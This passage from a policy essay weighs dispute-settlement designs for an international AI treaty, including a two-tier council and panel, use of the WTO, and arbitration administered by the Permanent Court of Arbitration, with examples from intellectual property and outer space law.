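A treaty could also have a council handle disputes between the two strongest states, and an independent panel handle disputes among the other members and complaints against those members. This would be unfair, since the two strongest states would escape judgment, but it would still improve on the MIRI draft, in which they also judge everyone else.

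### Using an existing body

Many proposals assume that AI needs its own tribunal. Huang argues that it does because general international bodies lack the technical knowledge to judge matters such as algorithmic discrimination. Yet judges often decide technical disputes with the help of experts, and trade panels have ruled on hormones in beef and on genetically modified corn. A new tribunal would also have to find an office, attract its first user and build a reputation.

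Intellectual property is the best example of moving disputes into a body that already worked. For decades the main treaties on patents and copyright allowed states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, and none ever did. In the 1990s WIPO worked on a separate dispute treaty, but states never adopted it. Governments also included intellectual property in the agreements that created the WTO in 1995. They have since filed more than 40 complaints about it at the WTO, where panels are set up automatically and rulings are backed by the threat of retaliation.

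The WTO could not easily do the same for AI today. New subjects need wide agreement among its members, the United States is blocking its appeals, and tariffs are a poor remedy for a secret training run. An AI treaty could instead send disputes to arbitration. The Permanent Court of Arbitration could administer the cases, and its Secretary-General could appoint an arbitrator if a state failed to do so. Members would pay mainly for the cases they brought, so the arrangement would cost little if none arose.

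However, states do not bring cases just because an office exists to hear them. In 2011 the Permanent Court of Arbitration published special rules for disputes about outer space, with lists of expert arbitrators and scientists, but no case under those rules has become public. The rules apply only when both sides have agreed to use them, and space treaties do not require states to agree. An AI treaty would need a clause in which members accept arbitration in advance. Neither the United States nor China currently accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so in a dispute between them, consent would have to come from that clause.
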